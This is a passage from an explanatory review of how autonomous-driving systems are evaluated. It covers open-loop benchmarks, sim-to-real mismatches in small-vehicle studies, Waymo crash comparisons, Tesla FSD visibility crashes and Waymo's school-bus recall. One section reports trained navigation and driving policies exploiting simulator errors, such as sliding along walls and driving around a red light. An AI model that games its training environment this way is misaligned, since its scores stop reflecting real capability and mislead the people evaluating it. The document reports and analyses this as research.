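A standard approximation puts the 95 per cent range for a correlation of 0.90 among eight systems at roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the three weakest systems, which rank last, in the same order, on both tests. Among the top five, the squared differences in rank still add up to 8, but the rank correlation is only 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. A developer choosing between strong systems would be relying on this weaker correlation.

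The eight are not a random sample either. Developers decide which results to publish, and they have less reason to report a benchmark on which their system did badly. The field also improved between UniAD in 2023 and SparseDriveV2 in 2026. If newer systems score higher on both tests, the two will tend to agree, even if scores on one don't predict scores on the other among systems of the same age.

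A system's two scores may also come from different trained networks. For example, Kim and colleagues trained SafeDrive on real recordings with three cameras for NAVSIM, then separately on CARLA data with four cameras for Bench2Drive. The correlation therefore suggests that a design that does well on one test tends to do well on the other after retraining, but it doesn't show that a particular network's NAVSIM score predicts how that network will drive.

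Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo on a single family of networks, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the researchers added data and computing power. Wang and colleagues say the relationship did not hold across different families. An open-loop score may therefore be more useful for tracking one team's progress than for ranking rival systems.

### Starting the car off its path

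NAVSIM-v2 can expose a system that recovers badly, because some of its tests start the car away from the path the human driver took. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes its two-stage method.

The system first plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded moment, and the software works out where the car would end up. The system then plans again from several positions around the place the human had reached by then. These positions lie up to two metres to either side and at various distances along the road. The researchers render the camera views for them in advance, using the same technique as HUGSIM. Positions close to where the car would really have ended up count for most:

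final score = first score × weighted average of the second scores

Suppose a system scores 0.9 in the first stage. In the second, it scores 0.4 from the nearest position, which has a weight of 0.75, and 0.8 from another, which has a weight of 0.25. The weighted average is 0.5, so the final score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, compared with 0.9 on a single-stage test.

Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, which means the two-stage score accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results. The best one-stage version had a correlation of 0.83 and accounted for about 70 per cent. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The two-stage test also requires less computation, because each scene needs about 13 plans instead of 80.

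The 83 planners are a much larger sample than eight, but are variants of only five basic designs. They also received the exact state of each scene, so the rendered images did not affect the correlation. Both tests used nuPlan scenes and moved the surrounding traffic by the same simple rule, which probably strengthened the correlation.

The researchers checked the rendered images separately, using a camera-based planner trained only on real data. It scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images of the same moments, and 44.2 on rendered images from the positions off the path. It picked out roads and vehicles about equally well in both sets of rendered images, so most of the drop seems to come from the unfamiliar positions rather than from flaws in the images.

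The harder, two-stage test leaves far more room for improvement. *CLOVER* (2026) reports a score of 94.5 on the original NAVSIM, almost equal to the human drivers' 94.8, but only 48.3 on the two-stage test. In March 2026 the best camera-based system on the public leaderboard, DrivoR, had 54.5. Its score for keeping to its lane fell from 94.8 at the recorded positions to 56.0 at the other positions. A network that used only the car's own motion, an approach that had worked very well on nuScenes, scored 14.1.

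### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) proposes a metric that still compares the system with a human or expert driver, but gives more weight to moments when the system is unsure what to do. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an ordinary average mostly measures performance where little can go wrong.

To measure this uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its connections switched off. If the outputs vary a lot, the moment gets a large weight:

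weighted error = average of (uncertainty^γ × error)

The exponent γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. The full metric adds together several kinds of error, each weighted in this way.

A recorded drive might have ten moments, nine on an empty road with a weight of 1 each and one at a busy crossing with a weight of 9. One system has an error of 0.2 at every moment. Another has an error of 0.1 on the empty road and 1.1 at the crossing. Both have an unweighted average error of 0.2, but their weighted errors are 0.36 and 1.08. The metric identifies the system that fails at the crossing only if that system is also uncertain there, so it would miss a network that is confidently wrong.

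Aich and colleagues tested 82 models in CARLA on routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The strength of the correlation with Driving Score was 0.69 for the new metric and about 0.61 for the best older one, so the new metric explained less than half of the variation. Measuring uncertainty by comparing separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80 but took more computation. All 82 models were variants of one design, TransFuser. The researchers had impaired some of them to get a wide range of driving ability, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

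NAVSIM's score predicted closed-loop driving less well in CARLA than it had in nuPlan. Aich and colleagues suggest that this is because the score is based on simplifying assumptions about how other road users react, which suit nuPlan better than CARLA. A metric's correlation with closed-loop driving therefore depends partly on the simulator used.

Aich and colleagues also tested their metric, the uncertainty-weighted error, on physical vehicles, though only small ones. Indoors, on a level floor with constant lighting, a small robot car drove among traffic lights and moving toys. The new metric had the strongest correlation with every measure of driving they used. Outdoors, they drove a converted remote-controlled car with one camera around a pedestrian plaza, on a route with five turns and three people crossing. There the new metric was best at predicting whether the car would finish its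 route, but the ordinary error in steering and throttle tracked Driving Score better. They leave tests on full-sized cars to future work.

### Agreement with a simulator

Apart from those small vehicles, all the closed-loop driving in these comparisons took place in CARLA or nuPlan. Cao and colleagues say they neither demonstrate nor claim a correlation with real-vehicle performance. The 0.90 correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive doesn't establish one either, because Bench2Drive is also a simulation.

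A strong link between two tests does not guarantee a link between the first test and the road. If *p* is the correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and *q* is the correlation between Bench2Drive and real driving, the correlation between NAVSIM and real driving must lie between

p × q − √((1 − p²)(1 − q²)) and p × q + √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is, say, 0.5, the range is 0.07 to 0.83. NAVSIM scores might predict performance on real roads well or hardly at all, and we could not tell which from the comparison with Bench2Drive.

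NAVSIM could even be the better guide of the two, because its images are real. When their results for SafeDrive conflict, the scores alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends testing on both kinds of benchmark, which is sensible because each tests some things the other misses. But both can also miss the same problem. For example, neither shows how well lidar works in heavy rain, so a system whose lidar fails in those conditions could rank first on both.

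## Whether simulator results match tests with physical vehicles

The most direct way to find out whether a simulator predicts real driving is to run the same software in the simulator and in a physical vehicle.

Researchers first build a virtual copy of a physical place, with the same road layout, obstacles and camera position. They start the simulated and physical vehicles from the same spot and score both drives by the same rule. They repeat each drive several times, because a physical vehicle never drives exactly the same way twice. Without repeats, they could mistake ordinary variation for a fault in the simulator.

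It is also hard to guarantee that a vehicle runs the same software that was tested in the simulator. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, one practitioner warned that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the limited computers in a vehicle.

### Scores, rankings and individual failures

A car can get the same score in simulation and on a track while failing different tests. Suppose it passes six of ten tests in each, but fails tests 1 to 4 in simulation and tests 5 to 8 on the track. Engineers who relied on the simulation would miss all four track failures and spend their time on faults that don't occur there.

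A simulator can rank driving systems in the same order as track tests even when its scores differ. If three systems score 90, 80 and 70 in simulation but 60, 50 and 40 on the track, the simulator overstates each score by 30 points but still shows which system is best. Its results can be used to choose between the systems, but not to decide whether any of them is safe.

The hardest standard for a simulator is that the car fails the same individual tests in simulation as it does physically. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but fails physically, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. They want researchers to publish how often each combination of results occurs, because a single agreement figure can mislead. If a car passes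 95 per cent of tests in each setting and the results are unrelated, they will still agree in 90.5 per cent of tests (0.95² + 0.05²).

### Four ways to test one small car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small indoor car with a camera and a short-range lidar. The camera system is an end-to-end network trained on 50 laps of real driving. The modular lidar system groups lidar points into obstacles, and a planner steers around them. Motion-capture cameras around the track supplied the car's position, so the study did not test whether the lidar system could locate the car.

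The researchers ran both systems in four ways. In pure simulation, the car and its sensors were virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the physical car drove around the room, but its software received simulated sensor data for the car's current position. In mixed reality, the car used its own sensors, and they inserted simulated obstacles into the data. In physical driving, the car, the sensor data and the obstacles were all real.

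The easy course had two clearly visible obstacles on straight sections. The hard course had one on a bend and another immediately after it. A third course was in a different room, with an unfamiliar background and floor colour. The table shows how many drives ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track:

| System and course | Physical | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
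|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Over all 29 drives, the car failed a similar number of times in simulation (five) and physically (seven), but never in the same drives. All five simulated failures were with the camera system on the hard course, where that system never failed in the physical car. The simulator also ranked the two systems in the wrong order on that course. The lidar system never failed in simulation and the camera system did very badly, but the camera system was the better of the two in the physical car.

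Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the physical tests in every row, but the drives still differed somewhat. On the hard course, the lidar system's path in mixed reality was 0.84 metres from its physical one, compared with 1.37 metres in simulation, and it left its lane at slightly different places than in the physical test.

### What caused the mismatches

The researchers measured errors in movement by sending the same commands to the physical and simulated cars. The distance travelled in simulation was off by 30 per cent. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was about 1 metre, while the physical car's was 1.8 metres.

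Vehicle-in-the-loop testing almost eliminates these errors because it uses the physical car's motion, but it barely improved the predictions. The camera system still failed every drive on the hard course, and the lidar system failed two drives there instead of four. Most of the mismatch must therefore have come from the sensor data.

An extra test with the lidar system supports this. With its own lidar, the physical car had failed four of eight drives on the hard course because it detected obstacles too late. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight. The planner, car and course were the same, so the comparison directly measures, in a small sample, the failures that a test misses when it gives the planner exact positions. If the four failures had been scattered at random over the 16 drives, all of them would have fallen among the eight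 lidar drives about one time in 26.

With true obstacle positions, the simulated path was also only 0.25 metres from the physical one. The large errors in movement evidently had little effect on the path, presumably because the software kept checking the car's position and correcting its course.

The camera system had trouble with the simulator's images because it was trained on real ones, which looked quite different. In the new room, the network instead had trouble with the real background. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging scenery hid the difference between the rooms.

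The researchers ran the driving software on the same desktop computer in all four kinds of test. This made the comparison fair but left out the problem of converting networks to run on a car's own computer. They also acknowledge that their simulator's graphics were not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the gap.

### An earlier study with spoiled images

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran more tests on a simpler task. Their one-sixteenth-scale car followed an 11-metre track without obstacles at up to 5 km/h. They trained each of three lane-keeping networks twice, once on images from the physical track and once on images from its virtual copy. All six resulting models could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

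The researchers then altered the camera images during driving, using 19 computer-generated effects such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. This gave 285 pairs of simulated and physical drives. The networks completed a similar share of drives without leaving the track in both settings, 31 per cent in simulation and 28 per cent on the physical track.

The individual results matched less well. The researchers graded each failure by whether the car recovered and how far around the track it got. The grade was the same in simulation and on the physical track for 58 per cent of pairs, worse on the physical track for 27 per cent and worse in simulation for 15 per cent. Of 86 drives that the networks completed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical track.

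Some of this mismatch may come from the training, because the two networks in each pair had the same design but learned from different images. The multi-modality study avoided this problem by testing the same trained network in every setting.

The simulator's errors varied in direction. Stocco and colleagues also added patterns designed to mislead the networks. These attacks did more damage in simulation in 16 of 36 cases and were never more harmful on the physical track. The researchers think noise in real images makes such precise patterns less effective.

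They also found that the networks' steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and in the physical tests, although the physical car followed a jerkier path than the simulated one. Comparing only the commands would have made the simulator look accurate.

One of their findings could make physical testing cheaper. They estimated each network's uncertainty during its simulated drives, using the same technique that *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* later applied to recorded drives. Of the 86 drives that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the physical track. Repeating only the 42 most uncertain drives on the track would have found 21 of those failures, compared with about 12 for 42 drives chosen at random.

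### Translating simulated images into realistic ones

Unfamiliar images cause many of these mismatches, so one remedy is to redraw simulated images to look real. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested two networks that do this, pix2pix and CycleGAN, in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*.

Pix2pix and CycleGAN both train two neural networks against each other. One redraws the simulated image, and the other learns to distinguish the result from a real photograph, which pushes the first to produce more convincing images. Pix2pix trains on matched pairs of simulated and real images of the same scene. CycleGAN works without pairs by learning to translate in both directions, and training penalises it when an image translated there and back differs from the original.

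A translation network may produce a convincing image that leaves out a car or adds one that wasn't in the original. The driving system would then take a different test from the one the engineers designed.

The researchers tried both networks on two tasks, detecting vehicles and keeping a small car in its lane. How much the translation helped depended on the task. Thirteen standard measures of image quality did not consistently track how the driving networks behaved. A measure that the researchers retrained for each task matched their behavior more closely. A developer therefore can't choose a translation network just by how realistic its images are.

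In the multi-modality study, mixed-reality images scored 0.93 for similarity to real ones, where 1 means identical, while fully simulated images scored 0.21. Most of each mixed image was real, so a high score was to be expected. The matching failures are much better evidence for mixed reality than the similarity scores.

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested single images, not closed-loop driving, so their results don't show whether translation would have corrected the failures in the table.

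### Robots that exploited their simulator

A policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, then ran nine navigation programs in the copy and on a wheeled robot in the real laboratory. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

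The main cause was how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, as characters do in many video games. The programs learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through spaces where a physical robot couldn't pass. The shortcuts failed in the physical tests because the robot couldn't slide that way.

Training rewards any behavior that works in the simulator, even if it works only because of a mistake in the simulated physics. The self-play policies from Tartu similarly learned to drive around the end of a simulated red light. Such exploits can make a ranking of driving programs unreliable, because an error that raised every score equally would preserve the ranking, but exploits raise the scores of the programs that use them most.

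After the researchers tuned the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84. With only nine programs, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.41 to 0.97. Settings chosen to match one set of robot runs also tend to fit those runs better than new ones. Still, the study shows that correcting a simulator's physics can improve its predictions more than better graphics can.

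In *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, a master's thesis from Delft, Buitenweg (2025) trained driving networks in CARLA, then tested them in a much plainer simulator that resembled the miniature town where a small physical robot would drive. Performance in the plain simulator correlated strongly with performance on the robot. This suggests that a simulator can be useful without detailed graphics if it resembles the place where the physical test will happen.

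### An end-to-end robot in unfamiliar homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent robots to find household objects in six homes they had never entered. An end-to-end network succeeded 77 per cent of the time in simulation but 23 per cent of the time in the homes. A modular system succeeded 90 per cent of the time in the homes.

The end-to-end network had learned from simulated images, and real rooms looked too different from them. In the modular system, one part recognised objects in the camera image and placed them on a map, and another used the map to choose where to explore. A sofa looks much the same on the map whether the original image was real or simulated, so the exploration part could learn in simulation as long as the recognition part worked on real images.

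The small car's camera system had the reverse problem, since it learned from real images and failed on simulated ones. In both studies, an end-to-end network did badly when the images differed from its training images. The modular small car did well in the new room, as Gervet's modular robot did in new homes. But the car failed half its physical drives on the hard course because its detector was too slow to find obstacles. A modular design protects the planner from unfamiliar images only if its perception is good enough.

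Gervet and colleagues also found that the robots failed for different reasons in simulation and in the homes. So engineers who study failures in simulation may fix the wrong problems, even when the simulator predicts the success rate well.

### From small vehicles to full-size cars

Experiments with small cars and indoor robots show that these problems exist, but not how large they are for a full-size car on the road. Full-size cars have better sensors, and their developers have far more data, which could make the gap smaller. But these cars also drive in traffic and bad weather, which none of the experiments included.

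Speed also matters because a small, slow car can stop in time after a late detection that could cause a full-size car to crash. Suppose both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 1.4 metres per second, the top speed in the study by Stocco and colleagues, the small car stops in 0.16 metres, or about 0.6 of its length. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the full-size car needs 16 metres, or 3.6 times its length. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, only one investigated whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

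Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and physical tests of a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in Concord, California, and simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and then continues. They varied when the pedestrian started walking, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the pause. Then they repeated selected cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

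Track tests were unsafe in 62.5 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, and in one run the car hit the dummy. They were safe in 93.3 per cent of the cases that were safe in simulation. The simulator was therefore a good way to find dangerous tests worth repeating on the track.

The simulator would be less good at certifying that a car is safe. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 cases, and 50 turn out unsafe and 950 safe. At the rates from the track tests, about 31 of the 50 would be unsafe in reality, but so would about 64 of the 950. The simulator would have missed two-thirds of the dangerous cases, because even a small error rate across 950 passes produces many misses. The number missed would probably be lower in practice, since many ordinary cases are much further from danger than those chosen for a track test. Fremont and colleagues also tested only one kind of encounter,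 so their percentages may not apply to others.

The road drives in Sim2Val matched their simulated copies very closely, but that comparison used the smallest distance to another vehicle, not the number of failures.

More recently, researchers have tried to predict when two kinds of test will give different results. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios in a fast simulator that supplies exact state and a slower one with more realistic physics, such as CARLA with simulated lidar. They trained a program to predict whether the two would produce the same outcome for a scenario, then used the slow simulator only where the program predicted different outcomes. On average, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as using the slow simulator alone, counting only failures confirmed in the slow simulator.

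Engineers could use the same idea to decide which simulated tests to repeat on a track. Sorokin and colleagues tested the two driving systems only in simulation, although research vehicles in Tartu and Munich use them. A failure confirmed in CARLA might still not happen in either vehicle.

Published research contains little direct evidence from physical cars. In the survey by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 76 of 235 studies used a full-size vehicle, but only eight of the 235 reported how often a system passed its tests or a human had to take over. Four-fifths released no code, data or other test material, so outsiders can't easily check the results. The survey covered only peer-reviewed work, and companies may have much better unpublished comparisons.

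Even official virtual tests can leave out perception. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, requires physical checks of the simulation models used in its virtual tests. But it allows those tests to assume idealised perception, so a car can pass one without having to detect the obstacle.

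## What fleets on public roads show

Researchers have published little about full-size cars, but companies now run thousands of them without human drivers, and American regulators require the companies to report crashes. Those reports help show whether working systems have overcome the sensing problem.

Waymo has by far the longest record. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other cities. In August 2026 it announced "more than 200 million" driverless miles, and its safety page gives the total through June as 271.3 million. That is very close to the distance a system would have to drive without a death to match the national death rate. NetChoice, an industry group, says Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities.

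### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from operators of driverless cars. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rates by where its own cars drive. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

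The result is the number of crashes that average local drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| *Injury crashes by type* | | | |
| With another vehicle at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
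| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The totals in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

The rows for junctions and pedestrians are the most informative about sensing. Waymo cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, which would be very unlikely if the cars often failed to detect people. Waymo did least well in rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this row includes cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, and better perception would not have prevented many of those.

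Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. If the human figure of 58 is right, the 95 per cent range for Waymo's reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Deaths alone are too few for a useful comparison, because at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three over this distance.

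### How far to trust the comparison

The correction for unreported crashes doesn't change the comparison much. Without it, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74 per cent fewer.

Differences in driving conditions are harder to remove. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. The cities in the comparison get little or no snow, which can badly impair lidar. The human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison gives no estimate for freeway driving, which has since caused Waymo a good deal of trouble.

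Waymo can also decide not to drive. After one of its cars entered a flood in April 2026, the company kept its fleet off certain roads in risky weather. If a person drove into the same flood and crashed, that crash would still count towards the human average. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a fleet can beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with such drivers but says nobody knows how many miles they drive.

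The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers in the same places. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

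The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and covered an earlier period, but the difference shows how much the result depends on which crashes a study counts.

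IIHS was more critical of the federal data than of Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and among the driverless operators in the study, only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

On ordinary city streets without snow, then, Waymo seems to have solved sensing well enough to crash much less often than people do.

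### What Waymo thinks made the difference

In its August 2026 post on lessons from the road, Waymo puts the combination of cameras, lidar and radar first and detailed maps second. The software treats the map as another input, something like a memory, which helps in poor visibility and leaves more computing power for new things, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo also credits closed-loop simulation and the separate program that checks every proposed path. Another program, called the Critic, looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

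These choices fit the view that tests that provide exact state leave out the hardest part of driving. Much of the equipment gives the car information closer to what it would have in a simulator. The map supplies the road edges and lanes, which are part of the exact state in Waymax, and lidar measures distances that a camera can only estimate. Neither can show what is behind a parked van or what another driver intends. A planner trained in simulation would probably have less to relearn in such a car than in one with only cameras, though Waymo has not published a test of this.

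A safe fleet trained partly in simulation does not show that simulator scores predicted its safety, though people who expect simulated skill to transfer can point to those tens of billions of simulated miles. To show that the scores were predictive, Waymo would have to publish both simulated and road crash rates for the same software, but its safety page gives only the road rates.

Every number in the table came from public roads, but Waymo, the company with the most driverless miles, did not rely on road miles alone. It removed its drivers before it had these numbers, which it uses as a check after the fact. It bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, backed by test results. For winter driving, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) cites evidence from tens of thousands of miles in real snow, from closed courses where the car loses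 its grip on ice, and from simulation.

This evidence does not show which change mattered most, because Waymo made several at once and has not reported results with one of them removed.

### Cameras alone

Tesla disagrees with Waymo about which sensors a self-driving car needs. It began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and its driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras.

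There is a good argument for using cameras without lidar. People drive without lidar, so visible light must carry enough information to drive, at least when the driver can see. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, while IIHS describes the sensors on driverless cars as expensive and easily damaged in minor crashes. Customers' cars also cover far more miles than Waymo's fleet, though with a person supervising.

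Tesla also claimed in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough it described as "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare, one of the camera's worst weaknesses. The phrase suggests that the software uses the raw amount of light reaching each pixel instead of a processed picture, in which bright areas can merge into a white patch. If so, it could recover detail that processing throws away, but not light that fog or dust had scattered before it reached the lens.

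Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with several kinds of sensor, which shows that the combination works. Because none of those miles used cameras alone, they don't show that cameras alone would have failed. A Waymo post nevertheless says the miles have made it clear that "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough". A fair test would run the same software with the lidar and radar switched off, or retrain it without them. LEAD made a similar comparison in CARLA and found that the extra sensors helped, but CARLA's simulated lidar and radar data are unrealistically clean.

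Real crashes are more direct evidence against Tesla's position. NHTSA has investigated nine in which FSD was on and glare, fog or dust reduced visibility.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

One of the nine crashes, in November 2023, was fatal. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work the next day on an update to the part of FSD meant to detect poor camera visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla analyzed the crashes and found that the update might have affected three of the nine if it had been installed.

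In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In Tesla's replies, investigators found other crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In these cases, the software failed to detect the vehicle, and it also failed to detect that its own view was impaired. The second failure is arguably worse, because a system that detects an impaired view can slow down or hand control to the driver. The networks in Haklidir's simulated motorway had the same weakness.

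A benchmark that supplies exact state would have hidden both faults, because it gives the planner the position of the vehicle ahead in any weather. Artificial fog might not have helped much either, since the camera detector in S2R-Bench did far better in it than in real fog. Recordings made in real glare and dust could have revealed the missed vehicles, but the usual detection scores don't measure whether a system detects that its camera is failing.

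NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July it sent Tesla a long list of demands, including a technical description of photon counting and all the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA considers that document relevant to the limits of driving by camera, but its letter does not quote the contents, and the title alone is weak evidence.

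Nine crashes are also very few for a system available in millions of cars, although NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The file contains no crash rate and no comparison with cars that have radar. It shows that Tesla's camera system, as installed in those cars, could lose its view of the road without detecting the loss, but it doesn't show whether better software could fix that.

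### Tesla's driverless service

FSD in a customer's car needs a human supervisor, so its record can't show how well driverless cars perform. Tesla's Robotaxi service can provide that evidence, but it is still small. By the end of September 2026, it had driven almost 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. That is less than 1 per cent of Waymo's total, though the distance was growing quickly. On 3 September, Tesla added the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, to the service in Austin.

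Two million miles are too few to judge a fleet's rate of serious crashes, even if it has none. At the human rate Waymo uses for Austin, 0.17 per million miles, ordinary drivers would average about a third of a serious crash over that distance.

Minor crashes are more frequent, but the missing mileage that IIHS complained about makes their rate hard to determine. Cybercabs were in eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four happened in driverless service, all with the car moving at about 8 km/h or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board. These counts can't be converted into a crash rate without the Cybercab's own mileage.

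Some of the crashes may have nothing to do with perception. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes one that is officially classed as a remote operator collision.

In October, NHTSA also opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. The evidence listed in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) includes three videos but no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further. It estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars.

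Tesla claims that cars using supervised FSD have a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter strongly critical of the company, disputes Tesla's methods and calculates that collisions have been rising faster than miles driven, possibly because customers now use FSD more in cities, where driving is harder. City and other non-highway driving grew from 36 to 42 per cent of FSD miles between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. Both Tesla and Motorhead are measuring the car and its human supervisor together, so neither result shows how well the camera-based system would drive alone.

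Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. If Tesla delivers and publishes its driverless miles, the dispute should become much easier to settle.

### School buses

Waymo's best-documented failures look different from Tesla's. In most of them, the car detected what it needed to but then did the wrong thing.

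American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but began driving off while children might still have been crossing. Waymo explained the cause to regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software had long included a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved on to clear the way.

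The cars had detected the buses, so the sensors were not at fault. The software misinterpreted the situation by making a wrong prediction about the bus, then made a bad decision by prioritizing getting out of the way over staying put. Waymo's fix addressed the decision, so that the software would no longer prioritize clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus.

A planner test with exact state could have found this fault more cheaply than road driving did. The test would have needed a school bus with working signals and enough time for the car to stop waiting. NAVSIM's four-second plans would probably have ended too soon. Testers would also have had to rerun it after the August release, because the older software had the same feature but didn't show the behaviour.

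Waymo's own monitoring, 12 traffic citations and video of a Waymo car in Atlanta revealed the fault during road driving. It caused no collisions, so even a much larger version of the crash table would not have shown it.

Waymo installed the fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded came after a 5 November letter from Waymo reassuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five don't prove that the fix failed, since some cars may not have received it yet, but later events are stronger evidence that it did.

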